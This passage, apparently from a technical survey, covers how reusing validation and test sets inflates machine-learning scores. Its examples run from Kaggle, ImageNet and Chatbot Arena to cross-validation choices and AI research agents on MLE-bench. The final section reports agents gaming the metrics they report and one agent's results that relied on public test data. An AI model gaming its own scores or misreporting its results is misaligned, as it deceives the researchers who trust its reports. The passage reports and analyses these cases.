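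These averages include thousands of submissions that never led, so they could hide a larger inflation in the winner's score. The plots of the top submissions partly address this concern. An objection in the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper is harder to answer. The reviewer argued that dividing the brain recordings by person is the right design, because a model will have to work on new people. In the reviewer's experience, overfitting through reuse is worst when the data are nearly, but not quite, from one population. The study treated such competitions as outliers, so it left out the cases where a practitioner might most need the answer. Its reassuring results apply to large, randomly divided sets. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a broader history of the platform, also reports that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

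### Why the damage was so small

One possible reason is that the models are similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared the 66 ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had collected. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with 62 percent if their mistakes had been independent. This agreement reduces the random variation in the difference between two models' scores by about a third. The highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good models would then score about 0.4 percentage points too high on ImageNet's 50,000 images, compared with 0.6 for independent models.

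For a fixed list of models, the size of ImageNet limits score inflation more than the similarity between models does. A calculation by Mania and colleagues supports this. Even without using similarity, they could guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the scores of 257,397 models would all be within 1 point of their true values. Taking similarity into account roughly quadrupled the number of models.

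Similarity may matter more in an adaptive search. Such a search can branch in an enormous number of ways, but if most branches lead to models that behave almost alike, a short list of models can represent them all. Mania and colleagues prove that the bound on inflation then grows more slowly with the number of steps. The theorem requires such a list to exist for everything a researcher might have tried, including models nobody built. Models from a large random search and from an automated search over network designs on CIFAR-10 were also very similar. Similarity among finished models makes it plausible that the requirement holds, but does not prove it.

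Feldman and colleagues offer another explanation, the number of classes. As their theory predicts, overfitting became much harder in their simulations with random guessers as the number of classes grew. A good model reduces this protection, however. In their best attack on ImageNet, which gained about 3 points, they considered only the two classes that an existing model ranked highest for each image. This made the task close to a two-class problem, but few researchers would narrow the classes this way by accident.

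The number of classes can't be the whole explanation. The Kaggle study included 40 competitions scored by the area under the ROC curve, a measure used mostly for two-class problems, and most of these also showed little difference between public and private scores. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may also take in less information from the test set than the number of evaluations implies, because they mostly build on results that beat the previous best and ignore the rest. None of these studies varied one cause while holding the others fixed.

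### What happens when developers tune on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues produced overfitting deliberately, whereas the studies above inferred it from models that other people had built. They trained 36,000 models on five tasks to find out how much a developer gains by tuning on the test set. Two tasks, CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D (a small artificial dataset of one-dimensional signals), were image-like. The other three were language tasks from the GLUE collection: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

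The experiment used eight network designs for each task and ran 30 searches per design. Each search began with a new random split of the data into a training set and equally sized validation and test sets. It then trained 30 models, each with a randomly drawn configuration that included the random seed, and scored them on both held-out sets. The advantage of test-tuning is the difference between the best test score among the 30 models and the test score of the model that did best on the validation set.

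The choice of which held-out half serves as the test set is random, so this advantage also equals, on average, the ordinary validation gap of a developer who tunes on the validation set. It therefore directly measures selection optimism in a search with 30 candidates and no distribution shift. The table gives the range across the eight designs, in points of accuracy.

| Task | Examples in each held-out set | Advantage of test-tuning | Standard deviation between searches | Searches with no advantage | Changes in ranking |
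|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% | none |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41% | none |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 | 20% | one neighbouring pair |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 13% | one neighbouring pair |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.75 to 2.73 | 26% | none |

For 30 equally good models with independent mistakes, the formula from the previous section predicts about 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on MRPC. The measured values are well below that, as expected when models share mistakes and some configurations really are better than others. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 searches, the same configuration scored best on both the validation and test sets, so choosing by test score would have gained nothing.

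Tuning on the test set inflated the test score but did not produce a worse model. Fregonara and colleagues ran the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the new test set built by Recht and colleagues. Models tuned on the validation set averaged 86.16 percent accuracy there, and those tuned on the original test set averaged 86.12 percent. For an extreme comparison, Fregonara and colleagues also trained models directly on the test examples, and these reached 99 to 100 percent accuracy. Choosing among 30 configurations by test score closed at most a tenth of the gap to those accuracies.

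Two of their criteria need careful interpretation. They call the overfitting statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and task, but a model chosen by test score can never score lower on the test set than one chosen by validation score. Their measure therefore exceeds its threshold if the two rules sometimes choose models with different test scores. They also judge the advantage of choosing by test score to be small because it is usually below the standard deviation between searches. However, repeating the experiment averages out the variation between searches but not the advantage, which always favors the same rule.

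### Should researchers accept test-tuning?

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it, and they want researchers to report it openly. The rankings support the first claim. Tuning on the test set raised the scores of all eight designs by similar amounts, the winner stayed the same on every task, and the two pairs that changed places had been too close to separate.

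Tuning on the test set can change which design wins if only some designs are tuned that way. In the study's results, if the second-placed design were tuned on the test set and the leader on validation data, the second-placed design would win on three of the five tasks: MRPC, where it would score 87.13 percent against the leader's 86.23, MNIST-1D and RTE.

The experiment also covers only a mild form of tuning, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge. They drew configurations at random, so no result influenced what they tried next. Bayesian optimisation or a person who studies the scores could overfit more. Their searches were also short. They repeated one MNIST-1D experiment with 100 configurations instead of 30 and again found no advantage in about half the searches, but they also enlarged the held-out sets from about 736 to 10,000 examples. That change alone would cut the noise by almost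 a factor of four, so the repetition can't show how a longer search affects a small set.

They also did not measure how much the best score is inflated when many groups reuse one test set. If 1,000 groups each tried 30 fixed configurations, the expected inflation would double, from about 2 standard errors to about 4. Groups could add to it by learning from each other's results. Evidence from Recht and colleagues suggests that this addition was small for large image benchmarks, but there is no comparable evidence for a test set of 500 sentences.

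Open reporting is worthwhile in any case because it lets readers treat the number as a validation score. Accepting such numbers as test results is harder to justify, since readers rarely know how many tries there were. The error would be a tenth or two of a point on CIFAR-10, but on RTE it averaged up to 2.8 points after only 30 tries.

### Choosing which scores to publish

A public leaderboard can completely hide how many models a company tried. Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) ranks language models by having users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the platform and published the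 score of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place.

The researchers disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They tried the method themselves by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

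Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but choosing the highest of several noisy scores still tends to overstate how good the chosen model is. Margins of about ±21 points correspond to a standard error of about 11, roughly what 1,000 votes would give. With that much error, the better of two identical models will score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. Similarity between the variants does little to prevent this, because Arena tests each copy on different questions with different voters, whereas a fixed test set gives identical models identical scores.

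The two sides also disagree about a simulation. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, and in another that 20 variants add about 50. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated models differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. The objection is sound. Also, when variants differ in quality, part of the gain comes from choosing a better model rather than from luck. Arena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each, the normal approximation gives a bias of about 14 points.

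Unlike a fixed benchmark, Arena keeps receiving new votes after a model's release, and this is its main defence. The new votes weren't used to choose the model, so they dilute the bias. If a company picks the best of 27 equally good variants after 1,000 votes each, and the winner then receives 2,000 new votes, the inflation falls from about 22 points to 7. Using only the new votes would remove the inflation immediately.

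Fresh votes do not remove the real advantage of having had more variants to choose from. Arena considers this a benefit, since it helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that not every company knew about the option, and that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer can choose among variants. Arena answers that it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that the option was open to any company. Private tests also give a company more of the users' questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on such data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions in the style of the platform, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena points out that a language model, not people, judged those answers. The gain comes from training for one kind of question, which is a different problem from choosing a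 model for its lucky score.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does neither. Companies may test multiple variants, and only they see the results, but Arena marks these models' scores as preliminary until it has collected "enough fresh votes" after release. It doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

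### When to trust the order but not the scores

Moritz Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), argues that benchmarks are useful to science mainly for their rankings. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that accuracies do not carry over even between similar datasets, while rankings do so surprisingly well. In one experiment, researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on a dataset of noisy web images, built to match ImageNet only in size, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

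Hardt expects rankings of language models to be less stable. Developers train these models on different and often unknown data, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained on more material like the test. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Many leaderboards also combine scores from several tasks, and with some methods of combining them, adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

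Most of the noise in a combined score can also come from one small test. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied five variants of one language model on two tests, MMLU with 14,042 questions and GSM8K with 1,319. With the questions pooled, the variants' results had a correlation of 0.90. But a leaderboard that averages the two test scores weights them equally, so the smaller test supplies 91 percent of the noise. The correlation between the averaged scores was only 0.46. By the formula for correlated candidates, selection among such variants keeps about 73 percent of the inflation that independent ones would have, while the pooled correlation would suggest 32 percent.

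Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that used six fixed tests. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming that no developer had picked the best of several variants. Of the three convincing leads, the one held by the third-place model would no longer be convincing if its developer had privately tried as few as three variants. These results are consistent with the stable rankings that Recht and colleagues found, because their ImageNet models ranged from 21 to 83 percent accuracy, and differences that large survive almost any amount of noise or selection.

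Whether a lead is large enough to trust depends on how equally the competitors searched, since inflation that two models share does not affect their order. In the MRPC experiment, tuning on the test set raised the eight designs' scores by 0.99 to 1.58 points. This inflation could change the gap between two designs by at most 0.6 points on average if both were tuned that way, but by up to 1.6 points if only one was. A 1-point lead would therefore survive if both developers had tuned on the test set, but could be entirely due to selection if only the leader had.

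## Dividing the data and tuning when data are scarce

The image benchmarks and the large Kaggle competitions provided thousands of held-out examples. A developer with only a few hundred must decide how many to spare for validation, how to split them, which metric to use, how long to search and which candidate to keep. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that for choosing a model, a validation score with low variance matters at least as much as an unbiased one. The expected squared error of a score has two parts:

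E[(score − true performance)²] = bias² + variance.

Bias is the score's average error over many validation samples, and variance is how much the score changes from one sample to the next. A bias that all candidates share does not affect their ranking, but variance can, and the developer has only one sample to rank them on.

Cawley and Talbot demonstrated this with a classifier that had two hyperparameters. They trained it on a fixed set of 256 artificial examples and scored a fine grid of settings on 100 different validation sets of 64 examples. Averaged over the 100 sets, the scores closely followed the true error. Scores from individual sets had several apparent optima, and the best-scoring settings varied between sets, from ones that severely underfit to ones that severely overfit. When each validation set had 256 examples, the best-scoring settings were much closer to the true optimum.

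In another experiment, they generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples and adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the validation error. The average validation error fell throughout, but the average true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

The same thing happened on real data. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version has one scale setting for all input variables, and the flexible version has one for each. The two are identical when all the flexible version's scales are equal, so the flexible version's best setting is at least as good. Yet the simple version had the lower average test error on 10 of the 13 datasets. On one with 170 training examples and 13 variables, the simple version misclassified 16.7 percent of test examples and the flexible version 22.8 percent. On eight datasets,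 the flexible version had the better selection score but the worse test error. The flexible version had a statistically clear advantage only on the dataset with the most training examples, 1,300.

### How often tuning goes wrong

Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning in seven published collections of tuning runs. About 60 percent of the runs they counted had no overtuning. About 70 percent, including those, lost less than a tenth of their improvement, and about 10 percent ended with a configuration whose true performance was worse than that of the first one tried.

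These shares leave out the 38.5 percent of runs in which no leader truly improved on the first configuration by more than 0.001, or 0.1 points of accuracy. If no later leader was truly better than the first configuration, the search can only have ended level with it or worse, but relative overtuning is undefined because there was no improvement to lose. The failures that Schneider and colleagues counted amount to about 6 percent of all runs, and an unknown number of the omitted runs may also have ended worse than they began.

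The amount of overtuning also differed widely between collections. One, with neural networks on four regression datasets, showed almost none. In two others, more than half the runs overtuned and more than 15 percent ended worse than they began. One of these two comes from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* by Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), who tuned models on only 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. They tested every combination of four learning algorithms, three metrics and four ways of splitting the data on ten two-class datasets.

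Schneider and colleagues estimated the effect of each choice from 14,400 of these runs, each a random search over 500 configurations. The table converts their coefficients into multipliers. The last column is for relative overtuning and covers only cases where some overtuning occurred.

| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Typical size when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
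| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five random splits instead of one | × 0.77 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of one split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| Area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| Small neural network instead of elastic net | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
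| XGBoost instead of elastic net | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | × 5.0 | × 15 |

The learning algorithm made the largest difference. Elastic net is a linear model with few settings to tune, while XGBoost and CatBoost combine many decision trees and have many settings. The order differed in two other collections, where boosted trees were among the more robust methods and neural networks overtuned more. A method can overtune and still produce the better model, so the table is not a reason to prefer elastic net.

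### One split or cross-validation

A larger validation set gives steadier scores but leaves less data for training the candidates, and the best settings for a small training set may not be the best for the full dataset. Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples and a model that is right 80 percent of the time. Holding out 200 examples for validation gives the measured accuracy a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Holding out 500 reduces it to 1.8 points but leaves only 500 for training.

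Cross-validation largely avoids this trade-off. In the 5-fold version, the developer divides the data into five equal parts, trains on four, validates on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for validation. The configuration's score is the average of the five results. Every example contributes to the score, yet each model still trains on 800 examples. Because this produces five models, the developer normally retrains the winning configuration on all the data.

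Nagler and colleagues work out the variance of each scheme's score for large samples. Let α be the share of examples held out in each split. Relative to the variance of a score based on all the examples, the variance is 1/α for one split, 1 + (1 − α)/(Mα) for M independent random splits, and 1 for cross-validation. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 examples, 80 percent accuracy and α = 0.2.

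| Scheme | Models trained per configuration | Relative variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 80/20 split | 1 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Five random 80/20 splits | 5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 25 | 1 | 1.3 |

Five random splits take as much computation as 5-fold cross-validation but are noisier, because they validate some examples several times and miss others. Repeating cross-validation reduced overtuning with 500 to 5,000 examples, although in theory it has no benefit. The theory leaves out the effect of which examples each model happened to train on, which disappears in large samples.

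Cross-validation also led to better choices. With the area under the ROC curve as the metric, on a scale of 0 to 100, Schneider and colleagues estimate that 5-fold cross-validation reduced test regret by 0.7 points compared with a single split, and repeated cross-validation by 0.9. 5-fold cross-validation therefore helped about as much as doubling the data from 500 examples to 1,000, which also reduced test regret by 0.7 points. These are averages over all the other choices, and the benefit may be smaller for larger datasets.

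The winner's cross-validation score is still inflated. When Schröder and colleagues used 10-fold cross-validation and Bayesian optimisation to tune models for four two-class datasets, the winner's validation gap averaged 1.8 points of accuracy and ranged from 1.0 to 3.7.

### A new split for every configuration

Developers normally score every configuration on the same split, so that luck that affects them all equally cancels out when they are compared. Nagler and colleagues tested reshuffling, which draws a new random split for each configuration. With 80/20 splits, reshuffling reduces the correlation between the errors of two configurations' scores to a fifth of what it is with a shared split.

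By the formula for correlated candidates, less correlation means more inflation. If the correlation falls from 0.75 to 0.15, the expected inflation among equally good configurations rises by a factor of √(0.85/0.25) ≈ 1.8. Reshuffling would therefore be harmful if all pairs of configurations were equally correlated.

In practice, the random errors in validation scores are more alike for similar configurations than for dissimilar ones. Suppose 50 configurations in one region of the search space have a true accuracy of 82 percent, and 50 in another region have 80 percent. The developer validates on 200 of 1,000 examples, so each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Assume that configurations within a region make identical mistakes and that the mistakes of the two regions are independent. On a fixed split, an unfavourable draw lowers all 50 scores in the better region, and the developer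 selects a configuration from the worse region about 31 percent of the time. With reshuffling, some of the 50 better configurations will probably get a favourable split, and the developer selects from the worse region only about 20 percent of the time.

Reshuffling raises the winner's average true accuracy from 81.4 to 81.6 percent, but it also raises the average inflation of the winner's score from about 1.4 points to more than 6. Nagler and colleagues describe it as a hedge against all the settings near the optimum looking bad at once. Their theory and simulations suggest that it helps when many settings are almost equally good and only nearby settings share the same luck, and that it hurts when the best settings stand out clearly or luck shifts all the scores together.

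In their experiments, reshuffling helped most when they used a single 80/20 split and scored models by the area under the ROC curve. The final models were then about as good as those from 5-fold cross-validation over the same number of configurations, but needed only a fifth of the training runs. For this combination, Schneider and colleagues estimate that reshuffling widened the validation gap by 5.5 points but reduced test regret by 0.6 points and the odds of overtuning by 23 percent.

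Reshuffling made little difference to cross-validation, which uses every example anyway. Reshuffling usually made the final model worse when the metric was log loss and samples were small. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a single confident mistake can dominate the score. Nagler and colleagues assume in their theory that scores don't depend too much on individual training examples, and they note that this assumption typically fails for such sensitive losses. On average across all metrics and splitting schemes, reshuffling had no clear effect on test regret.

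### Choosing the metric

In the table of multipliers, switching from accuracy to the area under the ROC curve doubles the odds of overtuning but reduces its typical size. Log loss shows the same pattern. A likely reason is that accuracy is coarse. On 100 validation examples it changes in steps of one percentage point, so many configurations tie and the leading configuration is rarely replaced. The other two metrics respond to small changes in the predicted probabilities, so the lead changes more often and by smaller margins. Each change can replace a slightly better model, but many of the resulting losses are tiny. These lower the typical size because the size column includes only cases with overtuning.

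The divisor in relative overtuning may also contribute. A poor first configuration can have an extremely high log loss, which makes the total improvement large and any later worsening small by comparison.

Combining the two columns gives a rough overall comparison. If 30 percent of runs overtune when the metric is accuracy, the multipliers imply that 47 percent do with the area under the ROC curve and 35 percent with log loss. When these frequencies are multiplied by the typical size of overtuning, the area under the ROC curve comes out about a quarter worse than accuracy, and log loss about half as bad as accuracy. However, each run used the same metric for tuning and testing, so the results don't show that tuning by log loss yields a more accurate classifier.

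Tasks with two classes also seem more vulnerable than tasks with many. Schneider and colleagues found this in two other collections, but the two-class tasks there were scored by area under the ROC curve and the others by log loss, so the metric could explain the difference.

### Longer and smarter searches

In the curve that Schneider and colleagues fitted, the odds of overtuning roughly doubled over the first 250 configurations and changed little over the next 250. A long search is thus not much more likely to overtune than a moderately long one, though both carry some risk.

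The search method matters too. Schröder and colleagues ran random search and Bayesian optimisation 100 times each on 64 datasets, with 250 configurations per run. For the larger datasets, they trained on 1,000 examples and validated on 500. At each step, they averaged the validation gap over every configuration proposed at that step, whether or not it had the best score so far. Selecting the best-scoring configuration cannot affect this average, so any growth in the average gap must come from the search adapting to the validation set.

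The average gap did not grow in random search, but in Bayesian optimisation it grew significantly on 25 of 29 two-class datasets, 16 of 19 with more classes and 3 of 16 regression datasets. On the dataset examined most closely, the last configurations proposed scored about 0.8 points too high on average with a single split, and 0.5 points with 10-fold cross-validation. A plausible explanation is that Bayesian optimisation concentrates on settings similar to the current best, whose score is partly luck, and that similar settings share that luck.

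A larger validation set did not remove this effect. With 100 validation examples, the winner's gap was 1.1 times as large under Bayesian optimisation as under random search, and with 5,000 examples it was 3.3 times as large. The ratio grew partly because random search had only a small gap with 5,000 examples. Despite the larger gap, Bayesian optimisation found better models.

Schneider and colleagues seem to reach a more favourable conclusion about Bayesian optimisation than Schröder and colleagues. Compared with random search, two Bayesian programs raised the odds of overtuning by 9 and 21 percent but reduced its typical size by about a quarter. However, Schröder and colleagues measured the validation gap rather than overtuning, and a search can produce very inflated scores while still moving towards better models. Schneider and colleagues also found a slightly wider validation gap for the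 Bayesian programs, although for one of the two the difference could have been due to chance.

They also report that one of the Bayesian programs had lower test regret. This is weaker evidence of quality, because a search that tries only similar configurations will have low regret even if all of them are poor. In direct comparisons of test performance by Nagler and colleagues, both Bayesian programs did outperform random search, though reshuffling narrowed their lead.

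### Cautious ways to pick the winner

A developer can also try to avoid overtuning by stopping the search early. Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, start from a bound on the true error of the leader, the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Its validation error is r above the lowest that any configuration could reach. If no validation score is wrong by more than ε, the leader's true error is at most 2ε + r above the best possible. Once r is smaller than the noise in the validation scores, reducing it further gains little.

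The statistical model inside Bayesian optimisation provides an estimate of r. It gives an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each configuration's validation error. The largest plausible improvement is the lowest pessimistic value among the configurations tried, minus the lowest optimistic value anywhere in the search space. The search stops when

largest plausible improvement < s × √(1/k + validation size/training size),

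where k is the number of folds and s is the standard deviation of the leader's scores across them. In 5-fold cross-validation the square root is √(0.2 + 0.25) ≈ 0.67, so if the fold scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the search stops once no improvement above 2 points is plausible.

On 19 small datasets, this rule saved 32 percent of the tuning time for random forests and 14 percent for XGBoost, but increased the test error by an average of 0.4 and 0.3 percent, respectively, relative to its original value. A cruder rule, stopping after ten steps without improvement, saved 84 percent of the time but increased the test error by 3 to 5 percent in the same relative terms. Makarova and colleagues found some runs in which stopping early gave a better model, but on average it saved time without improving the model.

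Schneider and colleagues tested the stopping rule separately and found that it reduced the odds of overtuning by 42 percent. Yet the final models were worse almost as often as they were better, because some searches stopped before finding a good configuration. Schneider and colleagues also point out that no unbiased estimator exists for the variance of a cross-validation score, so the rule's threshold is uncertain.

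Another option is to finish the search but not choose the top scorer. *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation data* (Ng, 1997) shows that a candidate with a higher validation error can be the better choice. This can happen if some validation labels are wrong, though not in the normal model described earlier, where the expected true accuracy always rises with the score. If 10 of 100 labels are wrong in a two-class task, a perfect classifier scores 90 percent, and any candidate scoring higher must agree with some of the wrong labels.

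Ng's method estimates how many candidates a developer can compare before the expected true error of the one with the best validation score starts to rise. It then picks the candidate at the corresponding percentile of validation performance. If the limit were 20 candidates, the method would choose roughly the 25th best of 500, because the best of 20 typically lies near the 95th percentile. According to Schneider and colleagues, the method works well on noisy data but can be too cautious when there is little noise. It can't be used with Bayesian optimisation, because it requires independently drawn candidates, or with the area under the ROC curve, because it requires a metric that averages over single examples.

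A developer could instead keep back a separate selection set and use it only to choose among the finalists. This is a poor choice when data are scarce. If two finalists disagree on 10 percent of examples, the difference between their scores on 100 selection examples has a standard error of √(0.1/100) ≈ 3.2 points, which is too large to detect a typical difference. The search also can't use those 100 examples. Schneider and colleagues report that in Lévesque's (2018) study of 118 datasets, a separate selection set made the final models worse. Agents that run very long searches may benefit more from one.

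Lévesque had more success choosing the configuration that Bayesian optimisation's statistical model predicted to be best than choosing the one with the highest observed score. The prediction also draws on the scores of similar configurations, which reduces the effect of luck on the choice. This rule needs no extra data or training runs.

### A choice for 1,000 examples

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled examples for a two-class task, wants high accuracy, and can train 500 models. The configurations' true accuracies average 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and two configurations typically disagree on 10 percent of examples. The formula for disagreements puts the individual noise in a score at √(0.1/(2 × 200)) ≈ 1.6 points on a single split with 200 validation examples, and √(0.1/(2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.7 points with cross-validation. The table uses the normal model to compare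 four ways of using the 500 training runs.

| Plan | Configurations tried | Winner's real lead over the average (points) | Luck in the winner's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 80/20 split | 500 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 3-fold cross-validation | 167 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 20 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Cross-validation finds a better model than the single split, even though it tries far fewer configurations. Three folds look slightly better than five, but the calculation doesn't account for each model training on only 667 examples instead of 800. Schneider and colleagues cite a study in which two or three folds were often good enough for support vector machines, a type of classifier. For other methods, 5-fold cross-validation is the safer default. The calculation also leaves out any reduction in noise from repeating cross-validation,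 so the true result for the last row may be a little better than shown.

The best plan depends on how much the configurations differ. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of more than about 2.6 points, trying 500 configurations on a single split would beat the other three plans, because even a noisy score would then identify the good ones. A developer who expects such differences could test each configuration on one fold first and drop the clearly bad ones, but should still make the final choice only among configurations with complete scores. If the metric were the area under the ROC curve, a single split with reshuffling would also be a serious option. The table doesn't show how well it would do, because the normal model leaves out the chance errors that similar settings share.

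The developer should also score the default configuration. Under the 5-fold plan, the winner is expected to score about 83.1 percent. Two thirds of its 3.1-point lead over the average is real, so its expected true accuracy is about 82.0 percent. The default's score needs no correction, because nobody chose it for scoring well. The developer should therefore switch to the winner if the default scores 81 percent, but keep the default if it scores 82.5, even though the winner's uncorrected score is higher.

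The developer then retrains the chosen configuration on all 1,000 examples. If that configuration scored highest in the search, its score of 83.1 percent overstates its expected performance by about a point. Nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole search within each part of the data, can give a fairer estimate.

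## Long searches and AI research agents: limiting what the validation set reveals

The developer with 1,000 examples fixed the plan in advance and stopped after 500 training runs. An AI research agent usually has neither a fixed plan nor a set number of runs. It is a language model that writes a training program, runs it, reads the score and decides what to try next, for hours or days at a time. Each decision can depend on all the earlier scores, so the search is adaptive from the second model onwards. The agent can also rewrite the data preparation or change the whole approach, so nobody can list its candidates beforehand. If it writes the code that calculates the validation score, a mistake in that code can determine which model is chosen.

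### Why choosing by test score wins more medals

Researchers often test these agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent wins a medal if its final submission would have ranked high enough among the human entries. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo et al., 2025) measured the effect of having an oracle pick each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) reports that this raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. *ScienceFlow* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that a gap between validation and test scores can misdirect a search.

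Part of this oracle gap comes from luck in the test set rather than overfitting. Suppose an agent has built 100 models with a true accuracy of 90 percent and independent mistakes, and a medal requires 91.5 percent on 1,000 test examples. Each model has about a 6 percent chance of scoring that high. Choosing by validation score therefore wins a medal about 6 percent of the time, while the oracle, which chooses by test score, wins one more than 99 percent of the time, although all the models are equally good. Real models share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but luck must still account for some of the 9 to 13 points.

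The gap also reflects better models that the agent missed because of validation noise, which can happen without any overtuning. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe further faults in how agents score themselves. An agent may game the metric it reports, misread a program's output or draw a new data split for each candidate. In one case, an agent had to predict which of two chatbots a user preferred. Its code stored the correct answers as words but gave the scoring function a list of numbers, and the function returned a perfect loss of 0 whatever the model predicted. A search using this score would have kept the model as its leader indefinitely.

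### A fixed, hidden evaluation

AIRA2 is a research agent from Meta that runs eight workers in parallel, each with its own GPU, to improve or combine earlier solutions. Before the search, the researchers randomly split the labelled data once into 80 percent for training, 10 percent for guiding the search and 10 percent for the final choice. The workers see only the training labels. A separate program scores every candidate on the search examples and returns the score. The last 10 percent is not used until the search is over.

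To test this protocol, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents chose their own splits and reported their own scores. The table gives the average percentile rank in 30 competitions, where 100 means first place. The standard errors are about 4 points.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the fixed, hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
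| With self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

With the protocol, results were 15 points better after one day and almost 20 points better after three, although the paper's text gives these differences as 13.0 and 18.4. Without it, two more days of searching did not improve the results.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, not memorisation of the data, caused the overfitting in earlier studies. Their best evidence is that, in the full system, choosing the final model by the search score gave almost the same test results as choosing it by the untouched 10 percent. The agents had been trying to raise the search score for three days, and if they had tailored their models closely to the search examples, choosing by the untouched data should have given clearly better results.

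This comparison supports only part of the conclusion. It suggests that reusing a fixed search set did little harm to the final choice, but the search scores may still have been inflated, since inflating all the leading candidates' scores equally would not change which one wins. The search was also not especially long. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent with one GPU tries 1 to 20 candidates a day on demanding tasks. At that rate, eight workers would try 24 to 480 in three days. They expect that true overfitting could become a problem with more computing power.

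The experiment also can't show which part of the protocol helped, because it changed the splits, the scoring code and the selection data together. This removed lucky splits, bugs and gamed scores at the same time. A bug that always returns a perfect score is not noise in any usual sense. Keeping a model because it drew an easy split leads to selection optimism, or overtuning if the model replaced a better one. The evidence therefore fits the narrower conclusion that the agents did badly because they trusted lucky or faulty scores, not because they had learned the validation examples.

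This can be reconciled with the finding by Nagler and colleagues that a new split for every configuration sometimes leads to better choices, because in their experiments every configuration went through the same validation procedure. When agents design their own validation, some scores are much noisier than others, and a search that always keeps the highest score favours the noisy ones.

For a developer, the fixed split and the outside scoring program look more valuable than the separate selection set, which used a tenth of the labelled data and made little difference. But hidden labels protect a search only if the agent can't find the answers elsewhere. On another collection of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 11. When the researchers read its code, they found problems with five of those 11 results, including the use of public test data and pretrained models whose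 training data probably included similar examples.

### Thresholdout

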